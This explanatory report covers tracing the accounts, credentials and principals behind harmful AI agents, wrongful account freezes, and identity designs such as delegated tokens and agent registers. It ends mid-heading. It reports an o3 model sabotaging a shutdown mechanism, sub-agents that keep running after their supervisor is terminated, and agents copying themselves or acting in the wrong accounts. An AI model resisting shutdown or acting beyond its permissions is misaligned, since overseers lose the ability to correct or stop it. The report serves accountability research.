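# Finding the accounts and credentials a harmful AI agent is using, and the cost of naming the wrong ones

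## What has to be linked, and who holds each record

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little step-by-step direction. Agents act through accounts, which may include a bank login, an email address, a cryptocurrency wallet or a subscription to the service that hosts the model. When an agent defrauds someone or breaks into a computer, anyone trying to stop it must find out which accounts it is using and which person or organisation, called its principal, set it to work. The principal may have intended the harm, may have configured the agent carelessly, or may know nothing about the harm.

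Investigators have long traced the accounts of human suspects, and much of the method also works for AI agents, with two differences. An agent often works through someone else's accounts, so the named account holder may be a bystander. Many agents also depend on a model hosted by another company, the AI provider, which holds a record that ordinary fraud cases lack. If investigators make a mistake, an innocent person or firm can lose access to its money or software.

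### The chain of links

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities. A complete chain therefore has to end at a legal person, meaning a human or a company that a court can hold to account.

Most of the links are credentials, which are anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or a signing key. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's software to an online service. A service account is a login made for software instead of a person, and several programs often share one. A session is one continuous period of use. At a bank, it is everything between login and logout, and at an AI provider, it is a connected series of calls from one agent to the model.

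| Link | Who holds the record | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | The victim, or the service where it happened | Whether a person or an agent did it, and for whom |
| Account or network address that the victim sees | The platform, bank or internet company that issued it | The model calls behind the act |
| Model session | The AI provider | What the agent did with its tools and other logins |
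| Provider account | The AI provider | Which employee or program used the key |
| Paying customer | The AI provider's billing department and the card company | Whether the payer set the agent to work |
| Bank accounts and wallets | Each bank or wallet service, for its own customers only | Accounts held elsewhere, and who or what gave the instruction |
| Legal person | Banks that checked identity, company registers, the employer | Whether that person knew what the agent was doing |

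The link most likely to fail is the one between the account the victim sees and the model session. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with requests. That company has the traffic, but nothing in it identifies the AI provider, the session or the customer. The AI provider has a log of the session with a customer account attached, but it sees only the text that passes between the agent and the model, and it has no efficient way to pick out this session from all the others running at that moment. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed this pattern until Hugging Face's investigation was linked with the AI provider's.

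Chocron and colleagues, who tested a way of joining the two views, acknowledge that human attackers leave the same gap. Investigators can already close it in a single case by combining platform records, server logs, financial trails and court orders, but each case takes a separate inquiry across several organisations, and agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can complete those inquiries. Unlike a human criminal, an agent on a hosted model leaves a third party, the model provider, with a dated transcript of what it read and answered, for as long as the provider keeps it.

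The later links have their own weakness, because a credential leads to the person it was issued to, who may not be the one using it. Chan and colleagues compare tying agents to people with the way licence plates tie cars to drivers, but a plate leads to the car's registered owner, who may not have been driving.

### Tracing back and account search

Investigators use this chain for two separate tasks. In tracing back, they start from a harmful act and work towards the agent, the provider account and the principal behind it, which a victim needs in order to know whom to hold responsible. In account search, they start from an agent or principal they already know and look for every account and credential it uses, for example when a court wants to stop the flow of money.

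A successful trace links one payment to one session and one customer. It doesn't reveal the agent's other logins, because no one along that path necessarily has a list of them. The AI provider can read passwords or account numbers only if the agent passed them to the model. Otherwise they stay in the agent's tools, which run on the principal's own machines, where the provider can't see them.

Wallets make the list even harder to complete. A wallet is the software or service that holds the secret keys used to spend cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that an address on a blockchain, the public ledger that records cryptocurrency transfers, requires only a pair of cryptographic keys and no name. One person can create many addresses.

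Account search can't replace tracing back either. An investigator may list every account that a company owns and still not know which of them the agent used, or whether the agent was the company's at all. Tracing back needs only one correct path, but account search has to find every account, because an agent with one overlooked wallet can keep paying. No investigator can prove that there isn't another wallet somewhere. A financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives reports of suspicious transactions, can combine what several banks noticed, but those reports won't include activity that every bank missed.

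### Five situations

How hard either task is depends mostly on whose credentials the agent uses and where its model runs.

Some agents have accounts of their own. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a toolkit that lets agents create and manage wallets, and Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths whose holding of one token rose in value to more than a million dollars. If only the agent uses such an account, freezing it affects few other people, but the account may have no person's name attached. Regulators can require identity checks at exchanges and at custodial wallet services, which hold the keys on a customer's behalf. If the agent holds its own keys, there is no such check until the money moves to an exchange.

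When an agent works in a person's own accounts with permission, it is easier to find the person than the agent. Chan and colleagues observe that a bank login identifies the user by default because the bank has checked who the user is (some other services know only a pseudonym). According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent's call on a user's behalf often looks the same in logs as the user's own action. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* reports that in October 2026 large American banks were finding customers' personal agents inside online accounts, often logged in with passwords the customers had handed over.

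Reports conflict on how well banks can spot these agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent with a customer's password from the customer. Yet it also reports that Charles Schwab, a broker, blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites a banking source who told Reuters that banks typically spot and block such transactions. Schwab's figure covers only the attempts it caught, and none of these articles counts those that got through. Morgan Stanley told CBS News that it had observed no unauthorised agents, which could mean that there were none or that it could not detect them.

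Companies often let several programs share one login. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes service accounts as a common workaround for agents, but one that destroys attribution exactly where it matters. The records reliably identify the company but not the agent. Sharing logins can also lead an agent to use the wrong account by accident. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) describes an experiment that pooled logins from 99 simulated users and measured how often an agent acted in the account of someone other than the person who gave it the task.

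The trail is most misleading when an agent uses credentials stolen from a stranger, because every record can be accurate and still lead to the wrong person. The bank has the name of the account's owner, and if the thief also stole an API key, the AI provider has the name of a customer who never ran the agent. From these records alone, an investigator cannot tell a customer whose credentials were stolen from one who gave permission and now denies it.

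A principal can also run the model on its own machines. There is then no AI provider keeping a log, and no session, provider account or paying customer to link. Investigators can only trace network addresses, whoever rents out the servers, and the money. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the scope of their method, arguing that even malicious principals prefer hosted models for their abilities. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that ran an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets through Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Their argument fits the known cases, but those cases may well have come to light because a provider had a log. It also weakens as freely downloadable models improve.

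### The importer's purchasing agent

In an invented case that combines several of these difficulties, a 40-person importer runs six AI agents on one API key. The purchasing agent orders stock and pays suppliers using the finance manager's bank login, which she gave it to save time. Then it opens a wallet with a custodial service, moves company money into the wallet and begins paying a fraudster. At first nobody knows whether the fraudster deceived the agent, an employee set the agent up to steal, or an outsider has the manager's password.

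The bank sees a correct username and password, the finance manager's name, and transfers from the company's account to a wallet service. It may notice an unfamiliar device or network address. It cannot see the agent, the model session or where the money goes after it reaches the wallet.

All six agents' calls reach the AI provider under one key, one customer account and one payment card. Some calls may include invoices or payment instructions, but the provider can't see whether any payment went through. Unless the importer labelled its agents, the provider can tell them apart only by the content of their calls, which it has no reason to examine until somebody asks.

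The employer knows that the six agents exist, who configured them and what each one is for. It can see the gap in its books once someone checks the bank statement. It may not know that the wallet exists. If its logs list only the shared key, it cannot easily show which agent did what.

The wallet service's records show an account in the company's name, opened with the finance manager's details. Money comes in from a real business account and goes out to a few blockchain addresses. The records don't show who controls those addresses, or that software filled in the application form. If the agent had generated its own keys, there would be no wallet service to ask, and the only record would be the public ledger.

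Using only its own records, each of the four would settle on a different suspect. The bank would start with the finance manager, the AI provider with the whole company, and the wallet service with both. The importer may bear the loss in any case. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that, under the US state laws governing commercial payments, even an unauthorised payment order generally binds the business customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

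### Freezes and false matches

A freeze is an order or decision that blocks the use of money or access without transferring ownership. If the bank freezes the importer's account, 40 people may go unpaid. If the AI provider suspends the API key, all six agents using it stop, including five that did nothing wrong. Neither step affects the funds already in the wallet. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen", but that issuers of major stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze funds selectively. Whether anyone can block the wallet's funds therefore depends on what the agent put into it and who holds the keys.

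People easily confuse a test's false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags, with its precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly what the test looks for. Suppose the AI provider checks 20,000 sessions for the one behind the payments, using a test that catches the right session and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The test flags about 200 innocent sessions along with the right one, so its precision is about half of 1 per cent. At the same false-positive rate, precision falls as the thing sought becomes rarer, and harmful agents are presumably rare among all the agents running at a given moment.

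### The available evidence

Direct evidence on agents is recent and thin. Chocron and colleagues believe their 2026 paper is the first to define tracing an agent to its owner as a distinct security problem. In a 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues were still asking the public how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation. They planned to begin with agents inside companies and set aside outside agents from untrusted sources, where much of the fraud would come from. In mid-November 2026 the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments.

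Besides such papers, there are conceptual analyses, design proposals, a few controlled experiments, and incident reports from 2025 and 2026. AI providers and banks have working records and procedures, but these predate agents or take little account of them. The larger bodies of evidence are about people. They cover how cyber investigators grade their claims about who carried out an attack, how often money-laundering alerts and sanctions name matching flag the wrong customer, and what happened to people whose accounts were frozen by mistake. This evidence should apply best to an agent that uses an ordinary account at an ordinary bank, as the importer's does, and least to one that holds its own keys and runs on its owner's machines.

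## Conceptual analysis: should harm be attributed to the model, the deployment, the instance or the principal?

The importer's bank, its AI provider and the wallet service would each begin with a different suspect. Before any of them looks for more accounts, someone has to decide whose to look for, because "the agent" can mean several things. The model is the trained system that the AI provider hosts for all its customers. A deployment is one configured product or service built on a model, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. The purchasing agent is one of the importer's six deployments. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and memory, so the purchasing agent may have several instances in a busy week and none on a Sunday. The fourth candidate is the principal.

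Only the principal can own money. A model, deployment or instance can use a bank account but can't hold one in its own name, so "freezing" one of them means withdrawing access. The provider switches off the model or the API key, or the employer cancels the agent's logins. Freezing the money requires freezing an account that belongs to a person or a company.

### What each freeze would hit

| Unit | What a freeze would stop | Who would suffer by mistake | What would escape |
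|---|---|---|---|
| Model | All six of the importer's agents, and every other customer's agents on the same model | Every other customer | The wallet and the bank login, and the purchasing agent itself once someone connects it to another model |
| Deployment | Every copy of the purchasing agent | Suppliers waiting for orders and payment | The wallet, anyone else who has the bank password, and a copy of the agent set up elsewhere |
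| Instance | The one run that made the payments, if it is still running | Almost nobody | The next run, with the same instructions and logins |
| Principal (if taken to be the importer) | All the company's known accounts and all six agents | 40 employees and the suppliers, if the company was itself the victim | An outside thief, or a dishonest employee's own accounts |

The right attribution depends on what went wrong, which nobody knows at first. Suppose a fraudster deceived the purchasing agent with a false invoice. The same trick may have deceived other companies' agents too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a flaw in one agent's specification can repeat in every instance started from it, and that agents sharing a base model have correlated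 blind spots. Freezing the importer's account would not protect the other companies, but a provider would be unlikely to switch off a widely used model over one false invoice. In a case like this, the model needs repair, which the provider can do without restricting anyone's account.

If an employee configured the agent to steal, stopping the deployment ends the agent's payments, but the employee is to blame. If an outsider has the finance manager's password, the outsider can keep making payments from the same bank account even after the importer shuts down all six agents.

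Stopping a single instance does the least damage but is often the least effective option. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone terminates a supervising agent, but the sub-agents it started keep running unnoticed. Their remedies include a shutdown signal that passes down to the sub-agents and a time limit after which each sub-agent stops by itself. The importer could build in both remedies, but its bank could not.

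### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, divide the problem of identifying AI agents in two. Thin identity ties each act of an AI system to a human principal, much as banks' Know Your Customer rules tie payments to named people. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by sorting models, running copies and sub-agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the unit that caused the harm can be penalized. By a goal they mean a tendency to act in ways that bring about some outcome, and they do not claim that the system feels anything.

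Their opening story, set in 2030, shows how both can fail. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent whose label appears in the record.

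Thin identity is hard to establish partly because people have reasons to obscure it. Anyone who uses AI agents risks liability for them, so even an honest user is better off if the records don't lead back to her. It is also far easier to start a new instance than to steal a person's identity or register a shell company.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity would not be enough even if it worked. Principals may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. More importantly, a careful principal often can't foresee what an agent will do, and would lose the benefit of using one if she checked every step. They compare the agent to a shop employee who commits a murder. The employer may be liable in some cases, but it would be strange if the law could never hold the employee liable.

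To explain why the penalty has to fall on the right unit, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does wrong, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's acts and pass her own money to Betty before a court can seize it. Freezing an account has the same weakness, because if two copies of the importer's agent are working towards the same payment from different accounts, a bank that blocks one account leaves the other copy free to complete the payment.

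Copying an agent makes it unclear how many agents there are. A copy may carry over only the model, or also the instructions, or the whole memory, and two copies may each keep a different part of the original's memory. Agents from several companies can also in effect merge, working together so closely that one payment has several principals behind it. An agent whose model, instructions and memory change one after another may end up sharing nothing with the agent that opened the account. Short-lived instances may be gone before anyone has recorded who started them. Outsiders can't settle these questions by inspecting the model, because researchers still can't read goals reliably from a model's internal numbers, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different ends.

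A little experimental evidence bears on whether a model treats its copies as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This is weak evidence, since the models may have been responding to the more dramatic wording of the prompt. The test also gives an investigator no way to tell which of the importer's instances belong together.

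### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity that people own and AI systems run, called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. This remedy avoids counting agents. An A-corp can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owner must disclose the ownership in a public register and gives an AI manager a secret signing key. The manager can pass narrower permissions to other agents. Anything signed with a valid key counts as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp can't argue in its defence that a sub-agent exceeded its authority.

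The register would supply thin identity, because it links the signature to the owner. Thick identity is supposed to come from incentives. An agent needs funds and computing power to achieve anything, so an AI manager has reason to share control only with agents that pursue the same goals. Managers that choose badly will lose the A-corp's assets, and over time the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with consistent goals. This is an economic prediction, and nobody has yet observed it happening.

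Arbel and colleagues answer several objections. One is that they treat software as if it had human fears and desires. They reply that legal penalties need only change what an agent does, and that goal-directed systems already adjust to costs and obstacles. Another is that an AI system might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to turn on people. They reply that courts can find and confiscate an A-corp's assets, that a lawful way to gain resources makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping the offender. The last is that AI-run firms could come to control much of the economy. They reply that the gains might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that voters can still tax and license A-corps.

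The reply about confiscation matters most for freezes, but it works only if the agent keeps its money in the A-corp, and an agent that holds its own cryptocurrency keys doesn't have to. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would miss deceptive agents and trading partners who prefer not to ask. They want the law to eventually require registration and make businesses check an agent's credentials.

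Shruti Rajagopalan makes a more basic objection in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, she argues, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp has a human owner, but the owner may know nothing of its daily business. This makes it harder to find accounts, because investigators can question a company's finance director under oath about other wallets, but an A-corp's owner may not know whether any exist.

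Separate property could let a freeze spare the owner. Suppose the importer had given its purchasing agent an A-corp with its own account and $60,000 for a month's stock. If a fraudster deceives the agent, the bank can freeze that account and the importer can still pay its 40 employees. Some suppliers have to wait, but the agent can lose no more than $60,000. The proposal works as intended in this case. If the agent had instead defrauded an outsider of $200,000, the victim could recover at most $60,000 unless a court made the importer pay the rest.

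The protection also depends on the importer keeping its money separate from the A-corp's. Arbel and colleagues would keep existing doctrines that let courts hold owners personally liable if they mix their assets with the A-corp's, give it too little capital or use it to hide fraud. The agent can still use the finance manager's bank login to reach the payroll money, whatever the A-corp owns, so a court might well find that the importer had mixed its assets with the A-corp's.

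Another weakness is that limited liability settles who pays after a court has ruled, whereas a bank may freeze an account on suspicion. The register would name the importer as the A-corp's owner, so a cautious bank might block the importer's other accounts until it understood the connection. An owner who expected trouble could also empty the A-corp in advance. Arbel and colleagues, discussing a different problem, acknowledge that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and wind up the entity.

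The importer could get much of this protection today by opening an ordinary account with a small balance or setting up a subsidiary. An A-corp would add a signed record of each act, which banks would have to check. That duty wouldn't apply to people acting for themselves, so an agent with the finance manager's password would pass as the finance manager, and the bank would have no reason to ask for A-corp credentials. The scheme is therefore weakest where an agent uses a person's own login, which is also where tracing is hardest.

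### Looking only to people

Other scholars see no need to tell agents apart. Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, treats the legal problem as one of distributing rights and responsibilities among human beings when robots or AI agents do good or harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also write that the programs "are not the responsible actors". One reason they give is that many legal rules depend on whether the wrongdoer intended harm, and present AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do. If courts looked for intent in the software, they might hold nobody liable. Ayres and Balkin would instead use objective standards, which judge conduct against a required level of care regardless of intent.

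There is a strong argument for making the account holder, as the agent's principal, the target of a freeze. Every freeze falls on some person's money or access anyway. The principal stays the same however often an agent copies itself or merges with others. The bank has already checked the account holder's identity, so nobody has to build a register first. An account holder who knows her account could be frozen also has good reason to keep her password from an agent, or to limit what the agent can spend.

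Two works from 2026 support parts of this case. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, compare four ways to hold agents accountable. Monitoring agents, publishing their reputations and blocking harmful acts in advance are all useful, but none gives an injured person someone to sue. They argue that this requires a reliable way to trace the act to a definite legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate whether an AI system is a legal person from how to attribute its conduct, and conclude that attribution meets the practical need without personhood.

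The account holder is the easiest person to find, but not necessarily the right one to hold responsible. Ayres and Balkin want the law to consider the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use AI. The law firm Jones Walker's summary of Gervais and Nay gives a similar list of developers, deployers, integrators and users. In the importer's case, the responsible party could be the AI provider, whoever built the purchasing agent, the company itself or one of its employees. Balkin acknowledged that it is difficult to divide responsibility among people who may not be able to predict what the system will do.

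Attributing harm to the account holder is most mistaken when someone has hijacked the account. If an outsider stole the finance manager's password, she never authorised the payments and the importer is a victim. A freeze may still prevent further losses from that account, but it doesn't affect the thief or anything the thief owns. More generally, a definite principal may not be the responsible one, since the named person may be a straw principal, a real person who stands in for somebody else (He et al.).

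The principal may also be innocent. Suppose the importer had limited the agent's spending and checked its work, but a fraudster still deceived the agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that liability deters nobody when the principal could not practicably have prevented the harm. Defenders of the principal-only view can answer that objective standards already excuse a principal who took reasonable care. That answer works in a trial, where a court has time to examine what the importer did, but not on the day of the freeze, when the bank knows only whose name is on the account.

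Distinguishing between stopping a payment and blaming someone for it resolves part of this dispute. A bank may have good reason to block an innocent customer's account for a few hours while money is leaving it, but the customer's innocence should affect how much the bank blocks and for how long.

### When the trail reaches no principal

Sometimes investigators know which agent caused the harm and still can't name anyone behind it. Reid and colleagues call this principal attribution failure. They distinguish it from causal attribution failure, in which nobody can establish which agent caused the outcome, and they describe three ways it can happen:

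- Shared credentials: the agent acts through a service account that several principals share, or that has no link to any of them.
- Agents serving many users: the agent takes tasks from several people, and the organisation doesn't record who asked for each one.
- Missing identity links: the organisation's identity system doesn't properly connect the agent to an accountable person.

All three could affect the importer. Its six agents share an API key, and the purchasing agent uses the finance manager's login. If warehouse and sales staff can both send that agent orders, its log may show the purchase but not who requested it. If the employee who configured the agent has left, there may be no record of who is responsible for it now.

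Reid and colleagues regard all three as gaps in an organisation's controls, which it can close with mature technical standards. They recommend giving each agent a lasting identifier tied to a named owner. They are optimistic about systems in which one organisation governs every agent, but warn that separate organisations may not share an identity system or audit trail. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents, so a misbehaving agent can return under a new identifier.

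Some harms have no single culprit, even when the log is complete. Reid and colleagues call it "diffuse causation" when harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and investigators can attribute it only to the participating agents as a group. If one of the importer's agents approved new suppliers under a loose rule, another matched invoices to them, and the purchasing agent paid, freezing only the purchasing agent would leave the loose rule in place.

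The taxonomy covers searches that reach the wrong principal, as can happen with a stolen password or a straw principal, in less detail than searches that fail to reach one. This gap matters for wrongful freezes. Reid and colleagues also leave out cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so the taxonomy would not cover the employee who set the agent up to steal.

### Deciding before searching

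An investigator first has to settle the purpose of the search, because that determines what to look for. To stop the payments, the importer needs to find the deployment and every credential it can use. To get the money back, it needs to find the accounts that received it, whoever owns them. A court that wants to penalise someone needs to identify the principal and have evidence of what that person knew. It also needs both of the links that He and colleagues describe, from the act to the agent and from the agent to the principal, because a strong link doesn't make up for a weak one.

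These distinctions suggest a fairly narrow first response for the importer. The bank would cancel the finance manager's password and hold new transfers to the wallet service, the importer would withdraw the purchasing agent's permissions, and the wallet service would hold the remaining funds. Payroll would continue unless evidence emerged that the company itself was behind the fraud.

These works offer almost no measurements to show whether anyone could carry this out. The A-corp register doesn't exist. He and colleagues describe a Chinese national identity system for agents as it stood before its public launch, and report no results from its use. Reid and colleagues list possible controls without prescribing any. In the importer's case, the bank can cancel a password quickly, but the six agents share a key, so the AI provider can't reliably stop only the purchasing agent without the importer's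 records.

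## Design proposals and surveys: can a company's logs separate the agent from the person?

The importer's own records may not identify the agent either. Suppose the company's purchasing system records the approval of an $18,400 payment to a new supplier. Depending on how the importer set up the agent's access, the same act could leave any of these lines:

```
14:02  user=finance.manager                           approve_payment  $18,400
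14:02  user=svc-purchasing                            approve_payment  $18,400
14:02  user=finance.manager  actor=purchasing-agent   approve_payment  $18,400
```

The log line with only the finance manager's name shows that the system accepted her login. She may have approved the payment herself, but the agent, a colleague at her desk or a thief with her password would have left the same line. A network address might expose a thief abroad, but it won't distinguish her from an agent running on her computer.

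The name "svc-purchasing" belongs to a service account. If all six agents use it, any of them could have made the payment, and so could an employee who knows its password. Nobody used the finance manager's login, though she may still have told an agent to pay.

Only the line with an "actor" field contains both the person and the agent acting for her.

### How a delegated token records both names

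A token is a digital pass that a program presents instead of a password, usually for a limited time. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, lets a person give a program such a pass without revealing her password. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published an extension called token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. At the importer it could work like this:

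1. The finance manager logs in to the company's identity server, the software that checks logins and issues tokens. She receives a token with her name in the "subject" field.
2. The purchasing agent proves its own identity to the server with a separate credential and receives a token of its own.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the server and asks for a new one to use at the purchasing system.
4. The server checks whether the finance manager may delegate this work to this agent. If so, it signs a new token with her name as subject and the agent's name as actor. It can limit the token to one system, certain actions and a few minutes.
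5. The purchasing system checks the signature and the permissions, approves the payment and writes both names in its log.

The same standard also allows impersonation, in which the server issues a token without an actor field. The agent then has the finance manager's rights, and the purchasing system can't distinguish it from her. Even when the token names both of them, the log will contain only her name if the purchasing system records only the subject.

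When the purchasing agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, the server can place one actor field inside another, so that the token contains the whole chain. This works only if each agent makes a new exchange, because a sub-agent that uses its parent's token appears as the parent.

With the actor line and the identity server's log, an investigator can find out when the server issued the token and what the token allowed. They can also list every system for which the agent obtained a token, which is the closest a company can get on its own to a complete search for the agent's accounts. The importer can then withdraw the agent's permissions without locking out the finance manager.

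The line doesn't show whether she wanted this particular payment, because a token that lasts an hour covers whatever the agent does in that hour. An agent deceived by a false invoice leaves the same record as one following her instructions. A thief who copies the agent's credential appears in the log as the agent, though Google Cloud reduces this risk by tying agents' credentials to the environment where the agents run. The log can't distinguish two copies of the purchasing agent unless each copy has its own identifier.

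### Credentials from outside the system

In the importer's case, the transfers to the wallet would have had no actor field, because the agent used the finance manager's bank password and the bank doesn't check logins with the importer's identity server. The field is also missing when an agent uses a password it found in an email or an API key it found in a code file. The wallet account would also be missing from the identity server's list, because the agent opened it without going through the server.

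Delegated tokens can make a false accusation more convincing. If the importer's agents normally appear in the actor field, anyone reading the logs will tend to assume that an entry under the finance manager's account with that field empty is her own work. A completed actor field is fairly good evidence that something used the agent's credential, but an empty one is much weaker evidence that no agent was involved. Before relying on an empty field, an investigator should check whether the agent could have obtained her password.

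### What companies report about their logs

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 about the identities their companies' agents use. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 31 per cent had agents operating under a human user's identity, 43 per cent used shared or generic service accounts, 36 per cent gave agents dedicated identities, and 52 per cent used an application or workload identity, meaning one that belongs to a program. The figures add up to more than 100 because many organisations use several arrangements. They don't show how many companies' logs would name both the agent and the person it was working for, since a log can identify the agent and omit the person.

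In Baron's full report on the survey, 32 per cent of organisations could distinguish an agent's actions from a person's "very clearly". The survey's best-known figure, 68 per cent, covers all the others, including any that could distinguish them fairly well. The Alliance's own summary, *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), describes this 68 per cent as unable to clearly distinguish the two. In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25 per cent agreed strongly.

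Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), which covers a different Cloud Security Alliance survey, reports that only 28 per cent of respondents can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Both results can be true, because it is easier to agree that tracing is possible than to claim that it works everywhere and ends at a named human. But the gap between 69 and 28 per cent is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a measured failure rate.

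The January survey may also be unrepresentative. Aembit, a company that sells access management for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Baron describes the respondents as coming from organisations of various sizes and locations, but doesn't explain how the Alliance recruited them. People who volunteer for a survey on agent identity may be unusually worried about the subject. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

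Self-reports are more useful for learning how companies set up their agents than how well they can trace them. A security manager can check whether agents share a service account, but she can only guess how often her staff would mistake an agent's action for a person's unless they have been tested. A third of the respondents didn't know how often their organisations replaced agents' credentials, so some were probably guessing about the logs as well. A better test, which neither survey ran, would be to give staff log lines whose origin the researchers already knew and count the mistakes.

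The answers do support the narrower claim that borrowed and shared logins are common among the organisations that took part. These logins produce the two ambiguous log lines, so the importer's problem is probably not rare.

### Identity that works across companies

Even a company with perfect logs can't trace what its agent does inside a bank or a wallet service. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token applies to one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across several. They propose two further kinds of record, identity binding and agent IDs. Identity binding checks who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. It can cover several parties at once, such as the employee who uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work and their employer. An agent ID uniquely identifies one instance of an agent and may come with other information, such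 as safety certificates.

If the importer's bank and the wallet service both recorded the purchasing agent's ID, an investigator could match their records directly. An ID could also connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. But thieves can steal IDs, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and IDs help only if services ask for them. A service that deals only with agents can refuse any visitor without an ID, but this is harder for a service that also serves ordinary software, because ordinary programs don't have IDs. Chan and colleagues don't settle how detailed the records should be. They doubt that anyone could link every mouse click to an agent, and suggest linking groups of actions instead.

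Several current proposals share a principle called traceable identity. Each agent gets a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that expire, cover only certain tasks and can't pass from one agent to another. Developers build the login system, the company using the agent manages its credentials, and the cloud platform ties those credentials to the place where the agent runs. Somebody also has to decide what happens to an agent that keeps working after the session in which a person authorised it ends.

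In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. Its separate identity project starts with agents inside companies, so rules for outside agents, such as one that logs in to a bank with a customer's password, would have to come later or from someone else.

### The privacy objection and a split register

Universal registration would let whoever held the records learn what many people do through their agents. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Criminals could also use a leaked register to find the agents most worth attacking.

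They reply that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the link. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only under set conditions, much as internet companies identify customers in criminal investigations. This would keep people's names from the services their agents visit, but the intermediary could still misuse the names or lose them to a hacker.

The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe divides the register between two government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and issues a reference number that doesn't contain the name. The State Information Center connects that number to the agent's signing key and gives the agent a certificate showing that it is linked to a verified person. A service can require proof of this certificate at each call and keep the proof, but it never learns who the person is.

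To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the State Information Center to reveal the reference number. The authority then takes the number to the ministry, which supplies the name. Neither agency can identify the person on its own, so a hacker who broke into only one of them couldn't either.

He and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is limited, because both agencies belong to the same state and no technical barrier stops an authority that compels both. The system doesn't notify the person whose name it reveals, and no single body can audit a complete trace because each agency logs only its own step. They concede that a cryptographic design in which several parties must cooperate to unlock a name would resist abuse better, though it would be harder to run on a national scale. They advise against building such a register where courts can't restrain the tracing authority.

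The split register therefore addresses fears about companies and hackers well, but does little to address fears about the state. The objection matters most for an individual's personal agent and less for a company like the importer, whose identity is largely public record.

The system would also do little for the importer's investigation. For companies, a business registry takes the ministry's place, so the trace would end at the importer without showing who inside it had configured the agent. Sub-agents share their parent's key, so their actions can't be distinguished from the parent's. Registration is voluntary, and a login with the finance manager's bank password would leave no certificate to trace. The ministry verifies each person only once, after which a paid stand-in can link one agent after another. A defrauded supplier couldn't start a trace itself and would have to persuade the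 authorities to do it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

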